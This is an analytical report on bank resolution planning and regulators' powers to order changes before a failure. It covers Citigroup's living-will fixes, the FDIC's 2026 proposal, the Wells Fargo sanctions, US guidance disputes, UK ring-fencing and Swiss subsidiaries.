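In their 2024 letter, the agencies required Citigroup to submit a list of the main repairs, with a timetable, by 1 September 2024. Its 2025 plan had to include reports on internal testing and an independent confirmation that it had finished the repairs, that its controls worked as designed, and that the derivatives results and the capital and cash estimates based on them were reliable. The agencies also thought Citigroup should send regular progress reports to them and to its board, pointing out any deadlines it had missed or extended.

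Citigroup responded by building a new financial forecasting system. According to its 2025 plan, the system produces timely financial statements for each material entity and daily reports throughout a resolution. Citigroup also centralised its data sources, added quality controls, and developed the ability to run several economic and company-specific scenarios with assumptions that staff can change. These repairs match the faults found in the fast and slow runs.

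The agencies accepted this in May 2026. They relied on the information in the plan and on reports by Citigroup's independent risk management functions and internal audit department. These reviewers work for Citigroup but are independent of the business they check. In the letter announcing the decision, the agencies do not mention a repeat of the fast and slow runs. On the counterparty problem, they write that Citigroup responded by "representing the ability to view, segment, and unwind" its derivatives at that level. It is unclear from this wording whether officials saw Citigroup do so.

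The evidence that Citigroup fixed the problem is weaker than the evidence that the problem existed, because officials found it with their own test but largely relied on the company's reviewers to confirm that it was gone. The Bank of England's tests in 2024 found important issues that some banks' internal auditors had missed. Citigroup's reviewers may well have been right, but a test with a surprise scenario would have given stronger evidence.

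In a new exercise, the agencies asked Citigroup to assume that its material entities needed more capital and cash than its intermediate holding company, which holds resources for them, could supply. Citigroup had to identify the gap, find ways to fill it and explain the situation to its senior managers and directors. Its options included selling assets faster, delaying non-critical payments and borrowing from the Federal Reserve. The agencies concluded that its forecasting was "robust and flexible".

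The agencies found no shortcoming in Citigroup's 2025 plan, but the data shortcoming from 2021 remained open. They expect it to stay open until Citigroup has dealt with the weaknesses identified in the 2020 consent order, so its resolution grade now depends on a separate enforcement process. The agencies have not jointly failed either of the two plans Citigroup has submitted since 2021.

The agencies closed the derivatives issue but left the data issue open, even though they had described the two as related. One plausible explanation is that Citigroup built reliable sources and controls for the derivatives calculation before it had repaired its data in general. In 2024 the agencies had asked for effective compensating controls until the wider repair was finished.

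### The FDIC's separate rule for insured banks

A plan under section 165(d) covers the whole group and assumes that the holding company goes bankrupt. An insured bank inside the group cannot use the Bankruptcy Code. Citigroup Inc., for example, writes a plan for the group's bankruptcy, but the FDIC would resolve its main insured bank, Citibank.

The FDIC therefore has its own rule, first adopted in 2011, for insured banks with at least $50 billion of assets. According to the FDIC's *Fact Sheet on Proposed Rule on Resolution Planning for Insured Depository Institutions* (2023), the rule is meant to give the FDIC the information it needs to plan and carry out a resolution. The FDIC alone judges these submissions, without a vote from the Federal Reserve. The rule has its own grades, "material weaknesses" and "significant findings", separate from the shortcomings and deficiencies in group plans.

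Hill has opposed parts of this rule for years. In 2023, when the FDIC proposed to judge each submission by a credibility standard, Hill called the standard "subjective and speculative". He argued that it would make the FDIC's board give definitive predictions about theoretical failures that nobody could predict well. He preferred feedback on specific problems to a vote on the whole plan.

After Hill took over the FDIC, it began to loosen the rule. In April 2025 it waived the credibility standard and much of the analysis of hypothetical failures. Hill defended these changes that October in a speech, reposted on the Compliance Alliance website, but said he still wanted banks to be able to quickly set up a virtual data room, a secure online collection of documents that possible buyers can examine before they bid. In a rapid failure, buyers without this information may offer less or stay away.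 ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026) reported that the FDIC planned to test whether banks could fill a data room quickly.

### The proposal of June 2026

On 25 June 2026 the FDIC's board approved a proposal to rewrite the rule. *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Amend the Rule Requiring Resolution Submissions* (2026) describes cuts to more than half of the required content. Banks would no longer have to write about strategies, hypothetical failures or obstacles to their resolution. The FDIC would stop deciding whether submissions were credible, grading their weaknesses, and testing capabilities under this rule. Submissions would no longer include a public section.

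The FDIC's proposal would raise the threshold for filing resolution plans from $50 billion to $100 billion of assets, and the threshold would then adjust automatically. FDIC staff estimated that this would cut the number of covered banks from 48 to 32, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*. All the banks still covered would file every three years.

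Banks would continue to provide financial information and details of their corporate structure, key staff and information systems. The proposal would add requirements, including a map of each bank's computer systems and more information on its deposits and certain financial contracts. Officials could use this information in the first hours of a failure.

A companion proposal would change banks' deposit insurance fees and include a "resolution readiness adjustment". American Banker's *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* reported earlier that month that the FDIC was considering lower fees for larger banks that could quickly set up a data room and give the agency advance access to key information. Together, the two proposals would replace part of banks' duty to prepare with a financial incentive. A bank that thought the discount too small could decline to prepare, and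 poorly prepared banks may need to do the most work to earn it.

Hill's case for the change is strongest on the long narratives, because no one knows in advance how a bank will fail, and an account of one imagined failure may be of little use in another. The same reasoning supports ending the tests less well. Officials found Citigroup's derivatives problem by changing the scenario and asking for new figures. The test showed that Citigroup's systems could not adapt, and it did not depend on predicting how the firm would fail. The agencies ran that test under section 165(d) and can continue to run such exercises there, but insured banks whose groups do not file 165(d) plans would lose this kind of check.

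The public comment period ended on 31 August 2026, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions* (2026), and the FDIC had not finalized the proposal by early October. In the meantime, it has exempted every covered bank from filing in October 2026 and throughout 2027. The first submissions under a new rule would be due at least 270 days after the rule took effect.

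The proposal does not change the section 165(d) process, which the FDIC cannot change without the Federal Reserve. In May 2026, Hill said in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that he expected to discuss "reconsidering elements" of it with the Federal Reserve. Jonathan Gould heads another federal bank regulator as Comptroller of the Currency and sits on the FDIC's board. He abstained from the vote on that month's letters to the eight US groups because he believes that "fundamental issues" with resolution planning remain unaddressed (Gould, 2026). He had set out legal and conceptual objections to the process in a speech five months earlier.

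## What may an authority order a firm to change before it fails?

Authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union can order a healthy bank to restrict its activities or sell assets if it could not be resolved in an orderly way. UK and EU authorities can also order it to rearrange its legal entities. In the best-documented use of these powers, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC placed growth restrictions on Wells Fargo for about four months, starting in December 2016. Banks have also made many changes without an order, because they risk a penalty if they ignore officials' guidance and feedback.

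### The US route from a failed plan to a forced sale

Under section 165(d), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, a failed living will starts a sequence that can end with the company having to sell part of its business. The agencies' joint rule, *Resolution Plans* (2019) in the Code of Federal Regulations, adds some of the details:

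1. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly find that the plan fails the legal test, and tell the company which deficiencies it must fix.
2. The company submits a revised plan, normally within 90 days. It must describe any changes to its operations and corporate structure that it proposes to make.
3. If the revised plan is late or inadequate, the agencies may jointly impose tighter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements. They may also restrict the growth, activities or operations of the company or any subsidiary. These measures last until the company fixes the deficiencies.
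4. If the company has still not fixed them after two years of such measures, the agencies may order it to sell particular assets or operations. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US financial regulators, and find that the sale is necessary for an orderly resolution.

Most of these penalties put pressure on a company without removing the obstacle, and only a forced sale directly changes the company's structure. Suppose a bank's payment systems belong to a subsidiary that has no contract to keep serving the rest of the group after a failure. A higher capital requirement would make failure less likely and would cost the bank money until it arranged a contract, but the bank would still have to arrange it.

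This leaves the company to design the repair, which makes sense because it knows its own systems best. But if everyone used the full time allowed, more than three years would pass between the original plan and a forced sale. The agencies normally have up to 12 months to respond to a plan, the company then has 90 days to revise it, and the two years begin only when the agencies impose restrictions.

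The rule provides no special appeal against these penalties, so a company that objected would have to challenge them in court under the general law on agency decisions.

### The UK power of direction

The Bank of England can tell a bank exactly what to change. Section 3A of the *Banking Act 2009* lets it direct a bank, its UK parent company or certain subsidiaries to take measures that it considers necessary to remove an impediment. The impediment may affect either the use of resolution powers or an ordinary winding-up. The Act lists examples of what the Bank may require:

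- selling specified assets, or limiting the bank's exposures;
- stopping or restricting an activity, including the development of new business;
- signing an agreement for services connected with critical functions;
- producing information relevant to a resolution;
- changing the legal or operational structure so that critical functions can be separated from the rest of the bank;
- setting up a financial holding company, which could give the authority a company at the top of the group in which to carry out a bail-in.

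The section also gives the Bank of England the power to set MREL, the minimum requirement for loss-absorbing capacity. The Bank of England can tell a bank to try to renegotiate debt governed by foreign law if a foreign court might not otherwise recognise a write-down. The bank is only required to try because its investors may refuse.

When the Bank of England finds a substantive impediment in a resolvability assessment, it notifies the bank, which then has four months to propose a remedy, or two weeks if the problem is a shortage of loss-absorbing capacity. If the bank proposes nothing, or its proposal is inadequate, the Bank of England must use its power of direction. The bank then has one month to propose a plan for carrying out the measures it has been directed to take.

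A bank can appeal when the Bank of England finds the impediment, when it rejects the proposed remedy, and when it gives the direction. Under the Act, a bank can refer a confirmed direction to the Upper Tribunal, a court that hears challenges to the decisions of public bodies. The direction normally has no effect until the tribunal case and any further appeal are over.

The Bank of England can make a direction take effect at once if it reasonably considers this necessary. It can also give one without waiting for a resolvability assessment. Its policy gives the example of late contingency planning, when officials need to remove an obstacle before they put a failing bank into resolution. The process under section 165(d) is slower, since the company must first have a chance to revise its plan.

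The Bank of England must give reasons for a direction, consider the bank's response and show that the measures are proportionate to the burden they impose. It weighs the threat to financial stability against the effects on the bank's business, the UK market and the wider economy. A bank that disobeys may face a fine or public censure, and the Bank of England can ban individuals from management posts.

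The Act also requires the Bank of England to publish a policy on how it will use these powers before it uses any of them. The Bank published its first policy on removing impediments in December 2015 and an updated one in December 2024.

### The EU measures

The UK power closely resembles the EU's because Britain adopted much of the EU power while it was a member state. That power is in Article 17 of the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, formally *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). In the text in force at the end of 2020, an authority that finds a substantive impediment must notify the bank, which then has the same four months or two weeks to propose a remedy. If the proposal would not work, the authority must require other measures, and the bank has one month to plan how to comply.

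Article 17 lists much the same measures as the UK Act, including sales of assets, limits on activities and changes to legal structure. It also explicitly lets the authority restrict the sale of particular products. For a banking group, the authority responsible for the whole group reports the impediments to the parent company. The same directive gives the parent company four months to propose alternatives.

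An authority that rejects the bank's proposal must show why the proposal would not remove the impediment and why the authority's own measures are proportionate. It must also consider how those measures would affect the bank, the EU's single market for financial services and financial stability in other member states. The bank may appeal against both the finding of an impediment and the measures.

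The EU amended the directive again on 30 March 2026. According to its title, the amending directive covers early intervention, the conditions for resolution and the funding of resolution.

The main differences are as follows:

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A joint finding that the plan fails, followed by a late or inadequate revision | An impediment, whether or not officials found it in an assessment | A substantive impediment found in an assessment |
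| **Measures** | Tighter financial requirements and limits on the business, then forced sales | Specific changes to structure, activities, assets, contracts, information or debt | Much the same as in the UK |
| **Time limits** | Normally 90 days to revise the plan, and two years of restrictions before a forced sale | Four months to propose a remedy (two weeks for a shortage of loss-absorbing capacity), and one month to plan measures the authority orders | The same as in the UK |
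| **Duty to act** | None: the agencies *may* impose penalties | The Bank must act if the remedy for a substantive impediment is inadequate | The authority must act if the remedy is inadequate |
| **Proportionality** | No general test, but a forced sale must be necessary for an orderly resolution | The Bank must show that its measures are proportionate | The authority must show this and explain why the bank's proposal would fail |
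| **Appeal** | No special route | Upper Tribunal | The directive requires a right of appeal |

The duty to act in the UK and the EU protects against officials who find a serious problem and then do nothing about it. But it may make them reluctant to declare a substantive impediment, because they lose some control over what happens next. The Bank of England can instead call a serious issue a deficiency, which does not start the legal process.

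### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's 2015 living will depended on the FDIC taking over its main bank, Wells Fargo Bank, moving it into a bridge bank, and then dividing it into regional units and selling them. In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) told the company that its plan failed the legal test because of three deficiencies.

Wells Fargo's plan contained material errors, and the firm had to resubmit its financial information. The original figures for the bank's liquid assets did not match the plan's account of how the bank would fail. On governance, the agencies concluded that senior managers and the planning staff might not have checked the plan properly.

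Wells Fargo had not finished identifying the shared services its critical operations relied on. It had said that the bank and its subsidiaries provided most of them, but the agencies wanted a map of where each service came from and which businesses used it. Without one, the buyer of a regional unit could not know what it needed to keep the unit running.

In 2014 the agencies told Wells Fargo to develop criteria for deciding how to arrange its businesses among its legal entities. The criteria in its 2015 plan were too vague to lead to clear action. Wells Fargo also had a separate set of "Guiding Principles", under which everyday commercial needs could take priority over resolvability.

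The agencies acknowledged that the company had made progress. It held more liquid assets than during the financial crisis and had eliminated many legal entities since it bought another bank, Wachovia, in 2008. The agencies gave the company until 1 October 2016 to fix the deficiencies, much longer than the 90 days the current rule normally allows.

The plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase and State Street had failed at the same time, but all four groups fixed their deficiencies in the October submissions. Wells Fargo fixed only its governance deficiency, the agencies reported in *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). Much of its approach to legal entities still consisted of a few sentences of aspirational guidance, according to American Banker's account of the agencies' letter, *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth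 Restricted*.

On 13 December 2016, the agencies prohibited Wells Fargo from setting up international bank entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. Both agencies' boards approved the decision unanimously. Wells Fargo was also facing criticism over its sales practices, but officials said the restrictions were unrelated to those practices (CNN, 2016).

The restrictions matched the fault fairly well, because they kept Wells Fargo from adding certain kinds of company while it lacked sound criteria for organising the ones it had. They did not restrict its existing business. The agencies warned that if Wells Fargo did not fix the remaining deficiencies in a new submission by 31 March 2017, they would cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their 30 September 2016 levels. If the deficiencies lasted two years, the agencies could force a sale.

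Wells Fargo submitted its revised plan in March. The agencies accepted it and lifted the restrictions on 24 April 2017, according to *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017).

The timing suggests that the sanctions worked. Wells Fargo had not fixed two deficiencies in the more than five months before October, but it fixed both in a little over three months after the agencies restricted its growth. However, in their December letter, the agencies also explained what the bank still needed to do, and these clearer instructions may have helped as much as the sanctions.

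The case is also weaker evidence that the agencies could force a reluctant bank to reorganise. They required Wells Fargo to write better criteria, map its services and show in detail how it could separate its regional units, but not to separate any of them. The bank was never close to the two-year point at which the agencies could have ordered a sale. The agencies have had no grounds for similar sanctions over any plan that the eight largest US groups filed in 2019 or later.

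### Orders that the public may not see

It is harder to tell how often UK and EU authorities have ordered structural changes. The Bank of England found no substantive impediments at the eight major banks in its 2022 and 2024 assessments, so those assessments did not require it to issue directions. But it does not publish findings on mid-sized banks, it can act outside an assessment, and its policy lets it decide whether to make a direction public.

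The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, is the authority for the largest banks in the euro area. Article 17 requires an EU authority to notify the bank and certain other authorities of a substantive impediment but does not require publication. The lack of a public announcement is therefore weak evidence that no bank has received an order. Wells Fargo may be better known partly because the US agencies announced their decision.

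Confidentiality is partly justified. If investors learn that a bank has a serious impediment, they may charge it more for funding or withdraw their money, which could cause the failure the authority is preparing for. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from judging whether an authority uses its powers consistently, or at all.

### How banks change without an order

The US agencies first tell banks what they expect through guidance and letters. In April 2013 they issued joint guidance that named five obstacles to an orderly bankruptcy, including separate insolvency proceedings and cash shortages. In November 2014 they told Wells Fargo which weaknesses to address in its next plan and warned that they could find the plan inadequate if it made too little progress. They clarified those instructions in February 2015.

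This guidance affected how the agencies judged the plans, though it carried no penalty of its own. In April 2016 they issued further guidance to all eight of the largest US groups for their 2017 plans. When they announced the Wells Fargo sanctions that December, they said they might fail any 2017 plan that did not satisfactorily address the guidance. A group that ignored it therefore risked a deficiency, and sanctions if it did not fix the problem.

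Banks also respond to grades that carry no immediate penalty. Citigroup, for example, built its new forecasting system in response to a shortcoming. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve and FDIC told the bank that they expected it to keep dealing with changes that affected its resolvability, and that they planned further tests when they reviewed its 2027 plan. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the agencies gave most of the eight groups only two broad areas for further work in this round of letters, one of which was to keep improving their internal checks and contingency strategies.

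The 2019 version of the Bank of England's *Statement of Policy on Restructuring Planning* explained how the Bank expected to use its power under section 3A to direct banks to prepare for restructuring. A bank could therefore make the changes before it received a direction. If many banks have the same problem, the Prudential Regulation Authority can instead make a general rule.

The threat of a formal order was real and probably explains part of this response, but it is hard to say how much. Four of the five US groups whose resolution plans failed review in April 2016 fixed the deficiencies before the agencies imposed any restrictions. But they also had to avoid alarming investors, and some changes may have helped with everyday management.

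### Has US guidance become binding?

Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, argues in a January speech, *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), that the guidance US agencies have built on the living-will requirement has changed banks' structure and finances without proper legal procedure. He accepts that section 165(d) gives the agencies a clear mandate to require living wills. He also thinks it makes sense for a holding company to plan its own bankruptcy, since its managers would have a role in one.

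Under US administrative law, an agency must generally publish a proposal and consider public comments before it imposes a binding requirement. Guidance is exempt because banks are supposed to be free to depart from it. Gould argues that the 2016 guidance was binding in practice. The agencies had just given five of the eight largest groups a failing assessment, they told all eight to "satisfactorily address" the new guidance, and they had the power to restrict or break up a group that persistently failed. The agencies proposed largely the same guidance for comment in 2018 and finalised it in 2019, after the groups had generally complied with the 2016 version.

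Gould says the guidance affects much more than the wording of plans. Under it, each group is expected to estimate how much capital and cash it would need in a resolution. Banks once hired Gould to check the models used for these estimates, and he considers them less rigorous than other financial models and heavily dependent on assumptions. Yet their results can limit how a group uses its money today, and have become part of the internal triggers that help determine when it would file for bankruptcy. The guidance's expectations about legal entities have also led groups to reorganise.

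ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026) reports that Gould abstained from the May 2026 vote on the feedback letters, calling the process "extralegal" and saying it had imposed burdensome requirements without notice or a chance to comment.

In their April 2016 letter to Wells Fargo, the agencies wrote that they had issued guidance to help the company develop a plan that met the legal standard, and that staff had been available to answer questions. This is a reasonable defence of the guidance, because the standard is vague. The 2019 rule defines a deficiency and an orderly resolution, but its list of definitions has no entry for "credible". Without guidance, a company might learn what officials wanted only after its plan had failed. Letters can also address faults in one bank's systems that a general rule would miss.

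Gould argues persuasively that the guidance was binding in practice. The agencies said in December 2016 that a group's response to the guidance could determine whether its plan passed. A bank might have been legally free to try another approach, but it would have risked sanctions if officials rejected it. The public comments in 2018 partly repaired the procedure, but they came too late for the 2017 plans.

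Gould's claim that the agencies failed the 2015 plans on expectations they had "never before publicly articulated" is less convincing for Wells Fargo. The company had received instructions on shared services and legal entities in 2014 and 2015, and it should have known without guidance that its financial information had to be accurate. His point still has some merit, because other banks and the public cannot comment on instructions sent in letters to one bank.

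He also criticises the agencies for citing "shortcomings" to press banks, a term he says is not found in law. Section 165(d) does not contain the term, but the agencies' joint rule defines it.

Gould makes a different legal argument against the FDIC's separate planning rule for insured banks. Congress never explicitly required those plans, and the FDIC based the rule on more general powers. Gould doubts that these powers authorize the rule, and argues that it gives the FDIC a "backdoor" into the structure and daily business of banks that other agencies supervise. In June 2026, the FDIC proposed narrowing the rule but not abolishing it.

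The requirements may be useful even if Gould's criticism of the procedure is right. One option he offers is for the agencies to turn the important parts of the guidance into a binding rule after public comment. Banks would then know what they had to do and could challenge the rule in court. But a rule takes longer to change when officials discover a new weakness.

Suska (2017), in *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime*, defends living wills but shares the concern about officials' discretion. He recommends that the agencies define "not credible" and analyse the costs and benefits of their requirements. The costs can be large. JPMorgan Chase said in its 2015 plan that more than 1,000 employees worked on resolution planning. A definition would limit how broadly officials could interpret the legal test, and a cost-benefit analysis would bring the US closer to the proportionality requirements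 in Britain and the EU.

The UK system deals with part of Gould's complaint by requiring the Bank of England to publish its policy before it can use its powers and by letting banks appeal. But banks can appeal only against formal steps, so a British bank that reorganises to avoid a direction has no decision to take to the tribunal. It too may bear the cost of meeting an expectation that no court has examined.

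Gould would also have banks submit living wills only every five to ten years. That would reduce paperwork, but a fault like the one in Wells Fargo's map of services could go unnoticed for most of a decade unless officials kept testing banks' systems between submissions.

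## How have banks' legal entities been rearranged?

Large banks run their businesses across many companies, but insolvency law deals with each one separately, as Lehman's failure showed. Since the financial crisis, regulators have pushed banks towards a structure in which a parent company does little except own the others and raise money from investors. Its subsidiaries hold deposits and handle payments, and could keep going if another part of the group failed.

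A trader employed by one subsidiary may agree a derivatives contract that a second subsidiary records on its books, while a third manages the risk. Under the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Final Guidance for the 2019* (2019), the six large US groups that deal in derivatives should be able to trace this for the vast majority of their contracts, for example 95%. They should know which company books each kind of trade, whether it passes the risk on, and why. Without such a record, nobody can quickly work out how one subsidiary's failure would affect the others.

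### An imaginary group, before and after

Suppose a bank sits at the top of a group and owns a trading company. The bank has 100 of loans to customers, holds shares worth 10 in the trading company and has lent it another 20. It owes 90 to depositors and 25 to bondholders, which leaves 15 of equity. The trading company has assets of 50. It owes 20 to outsiders and 20 to the bank, which leaves 10 of equity. It also runs the computers that process the bank's payments.

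The trading company then loses 24. Its remaining 26 of assets cannot cover its 40 of debts, so it fails and pays its creditors 65% of what it owes them. The bank loses 10 on its shares in the trading company and 7 on its loan to it. This total of 17 exceeds the bank's 15 of equity, so the bank fails too, although its own customers are repaying their loans. Its payments may also stop because the computers belong to an insolvent company.

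Now suppose the group had reorganised beforehand. A new holding company owns the retail bank, the trading company and a small service company that runs the computers. The holding company owes the 25 to bondholders and has made the loan of 20 to the trading company. The retail bank has 100 of customer loans, 90 of deposits and 10 of equity. The group's assets and outside funding are unchanged.

When the trading company loses 24, the holding company cancels its loan. The trading company then has 26 of assets and 20 of debts, so it can stay open while its managers sell it or wind it down. The holding company fails, because its two subsidiaries are together worth 16 and it owes 25. Its shareholders lose everything and its bondholders lose 9.

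| | Old structure, loss of 24 | New structure, loss of 24 | New structure, loss of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding company | Does not exist | Fails | Fails |
| Retail bank | Fails | Continues with 10 of capital | Continues with 10 of capital |
| Trading company | Fails | Continues with 6 of capital | Fails, owing outsiders 5 more than it has |
| Payment computers | Belong to a failed company | Keep running | Keep running |

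The new structure shifts some of the loss from people who were using the group's services to shareholders and bondholders, without making the loss any smaller. The example also leaves out the possibility that frightened depositors would run from a sound retail bank because it shares a name with a failed holding company.

### Holding companies that do almost nothing

The holding company in the example can fail without much disruption because hardly anyone depends on it except its investors. US rules are meant to keep real holding companies that way. Under the Federal Reserve's 2016 rule on loss-absorbing capacity, the top company of each of the eight largest US groups may not borrow short-term from outsiders or sign derivatives contracts with them. Short-term lenders could demand their money at the first sign of trouble, and derivatives counterparties could terminate their contracts.

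The rule also bars the holding company from having its subsidiaries guarantee its debts. Normally, a holding company's creditors receive only what is left in a subsidiary after the subsidiary has paid its own creditors. A guarantee would give them a direct claim on the subsidiary, so the holding company's failure could spread to it.

Under the US version of the single-point-of-entry strategy, the parent passes capital and cash to its important subsidiaries and then files for bankruptcy. On the first day, it may ask the court for permission to move its shares in those subsidiaries to a new company outside the bankruptcy. Creditors could object that they have had no time to respond, since the court will probably not yet have appointed a committee to represent them. The Federal Reserve and FDIC expect each group to prepare its answer to that objection in advance. In 2019 they described the strategy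 as "untested", and nobody has tried a hearing of this kind with a group of this size.

### US holding companies for foreign banks

A foreign bank may own a US bank, a US securities firm and other US companies through separate chains of ownership. American regulators then have no single US company whose capital they can measure or that can absorb losses. Since 2016, the Federal Reserve has required foreign banks with at least $50 billion of US assets outside their branches to put nearly all their US subsidiaries under one US intermediate holding company, which must meet US capital requirements.

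The US companies stay open as part of the group if the foreign parent's resolution works. If it does not, the US authorities can deal with them as a separate group with its own capital. US branches stay outside this structure because a branch is legally part of the foreign bank and cannot have its own shareholders or fail separately.

The US agencies have also extended their expectations about legal structure to some of these companies. Mondaq's *Agencies Propose Resolution Plan Guidance For Three Large FBOs* describes a proposal for foreign banks whose US holding companies scored highly on a measure of systemic importance, largely because they relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets.

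### The British ring-fence

Britain separates banks by type of business. In 2011 the Independent Commission on Banking, chaired by Sir John Vickers, recommended that banking groups separate their retail banking from their investment banking. The rules took effect in January 2019. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP10/26* (2026), a group with more than £35 billion of deposits from individuals and small businesses must put its retail deposits in a separate ring-fenced bank, unless it does very little trading.

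The threshold was £25 billion until February 2025. The exemption covers groups whose trading assets are below 10% of their tier 1 capital (the highest-quality kind), unless they are part of a globally systemic group. Five groups have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

A ring-fenced bank can take deposits, make payments and lend to households and companies. It can sell customers simple derivatives, such as currency forwards, but otherwise generally cannot deal in investments on its own account. It also faces limits on lending to other financial firms. It must deal with the rest of its group on the terms it would accept from an unrelated company, and it cannot become liable for the rest of the group's pension debts. It can regularly rely on services from the group only if a dedicated service company or another company inside the ring-fence provides them.

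These rules matter most when a bail-in is not enough. In the example, the trading company stays open after a loss of 24, and the retail bank would have been safe even if the two had shared some services. After a loss of 35, the trading company fails, but the retail bank survives because it had not lent to the trading company or relied on its computers.

The government now wants to loosen the regime while keeping its basic structure. HM Treasury's May 2026 review, *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth*, notes that the legislation assumes the part of the group outside the ring-fence would go into insolvency if it failed. Since the UK now has a developed resolution regime, the Treasury wants the Prudential Regulation Authority to consider other outcomes too. The Treasury will review the £35 billion threshold every three years, starting in 2028.

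The largest change is a "New Growth Allowance", which would let ring-fenced banks do business that the rules now prohibit, up to 10% of each bank's credit-risk-weighted assets (its loans and similar assets, adjusted for risk). The Treasury estimates that this could support up to £80 billion of financing.

A July consultation with the same title, *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), explains how the limit would work. Officials would measure a bank's use of the allowance relative to its size, averaging quarterly figures over three years, so a bank that used none of it for two years could in principle go to about 30% in the third. Other limits on market risk would still apply, but a long average is a weak control on a bank that expands quickly just before a crisis.

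The Prudential Regulation Authority also proposes to delete the restrictions on shared services, arguing that newer operational continuity rules achieve much the same result through contracts and controls, without requiring separate companies. There is a fair case for this, because the current ban has no exception for minor services. Banks complained that it stopped junior lawyers from working on both sides of the ring-fence and the two sides from sharing property management.

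But contracts protect a bank only if they contain the right terms, and some of Barclays' contracts still lacked them in 2024. The authority plans to finalise the change in 2027. It would be safer to keep the structural rule until the results of the current resolvability assessment come out that June.

None of these reforms is in force yet. The consultation on shared services closes on 14 October 2026. The bill that would change the underlying law started in the House of Lords and reached the Commons in September, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). The Treasury expects to put the detailed changes before Parliament in 2027.

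### Separate Swiss subsidiaries

Switzerland's two largest banks separated their businesses mainly by country. Swiss law requires a systemically important bank to show that the services Switzerland depends on, such as domestic deposits and payments, could continue if the rest of the group failed. UBS moved its Swiss business into a subsidiary, UBS Switzerland AG, in 2015, and Credit Suisse set up a similar company the following year.

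A national subsidiary is easier to define than a ring-fenced bank because officials do not have to decide which derivatives count as simple. It also keeps more kinds of business together, including lending to large companies and managing wealthy clients' money. But it protects people in only one country, so the same group's customers in London or Singapore gain nothing from it directly.

When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a sale of the whole group rather than using the subsidiary to save only the domestic business. Gould quotes the Swiss finance minister at the time as saying that winding up such a bank under the plan was legally possible, but "the economic damage would be considerable". The separation gave the authorities another option but did not remove their fear of what would happen to the rest of the group.

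### The US criteria for legal entities

The US agencies have not drawn a line between retail and investment banking of the British kind. Under the 2019 guidance, each of the eight largest groups writes its own criteria for deciding which companies it needs and what each should do. The agencies call this "legal entity rationalization". The criteria should achieve four things:

- Capital and cash can reach important subsidiaries easily. Ownership should be clear, with few intermediate holding companies, because money may get stuck at each one.
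- The group can sell or close particular businesses quickly enough to help in a resolution, along with the services they need.
- Insured banks have adequate protection from the risks of the group's non-bank companies. This does not extend to companies that the insured bank itself owns.
- The group has no more complexity than it needs, and few duplicate or dormant companies.

The criteria should also apply to ordinary business decisions, so that a group does not simplify its structure for one plan and then complicate it again with the next acquisition. Wells Fargo's 2015 criteria were too vague to guide such decisions.

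The approach suits groups with very different businesses, but it leaves a lot to judgement. The guidance sets no maximum number of companies and has no formula for "adequate" protection. Two groups could satisfy officials with different structures, and an outsider would struggle to tell which was easier to resolve.

The aims can also conflict. Putting each business in its own company makes it easier to sell, but adds companies and links between them. The US requirement for foreign banks creates an extra holding company between the parent and its American subsidiaries, the kind of layer that domestic groups are supposed to avoid under the criteria. The number of legal entities is therefore a poor measure of progress. Ring-fencing, for example, may add entities to a group while making it easier to break up.

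### What has separation cost, and what has it achieved?

Sir Keith Skeoch's independent review of ring-fencing provides better evidence. In 2022 it found that the regime had made large UK retail banks more resilient and given supervisors a clearer view of them. It recommended keeping the regime but aligning it better with the rules on capital and resolution, which had developed since 2011. These findings concern banks that were still healthy, and no British ring-fenced bank has yet had to keep operating after the rest of its group failed.

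Most of the cost estimates come from the banks. In 2013 the Treasury used their data to estimate that ring-fencing would cost all groups together £400 million to £1.2 billion a year to run. The Skeoch review later estimated £0.5 billion, or about £570 million in today's prices, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026). That is a little over 2% of the ring-fenced banks' 2025 administrative expenses of £24.7 billion.

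The Prudential Regulation Authority estimates that deleting the shared-services restrictions would save £28 million to £170 million a year. It assumes the restrictions account for 5% to 10% of the total cost and applies those shares to the 2013 estimate, adjusted for inflation. Using the Skeoch figure instead would give a range of about £28 million to £57 million. The authority expects the saving to be towards the lower end, and its estimate leaves out the one-off cost of reorganising again. Groups that already use service companies have less to gain.

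In the US, Gould argues that arranging banks so that they can fail may make them less efficient at serving customers. He doesn't estimate the cost. Judging by the British figures, it appears real but modest for very large banks, though those figures omit some costs, such as business lost when a ring-fenced bank cannot offer the product a customer needs.

### Should money move freely within a group?

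The argument for separation is strongest when a group has subsidiaries in several countries. If a foreign subsidiary already holds enough capital and cash, the local authority knows what it controls and doesn't have to trust the parent to send money. It therefore has less reason to seize assets or block payments to the rest of the group.

The opposing argument is that nobody knows in advance where losses will occur. Capital placed in a healthy subsidiary may be out of reach when another subsidiary needs it, so a group could hold enough capital in total and still be unable to save the subsidiary that made the loss. The Federal Reserve and FDIC accept this, and warn that placing too much capital in subsidiaries can be "self-defeating".

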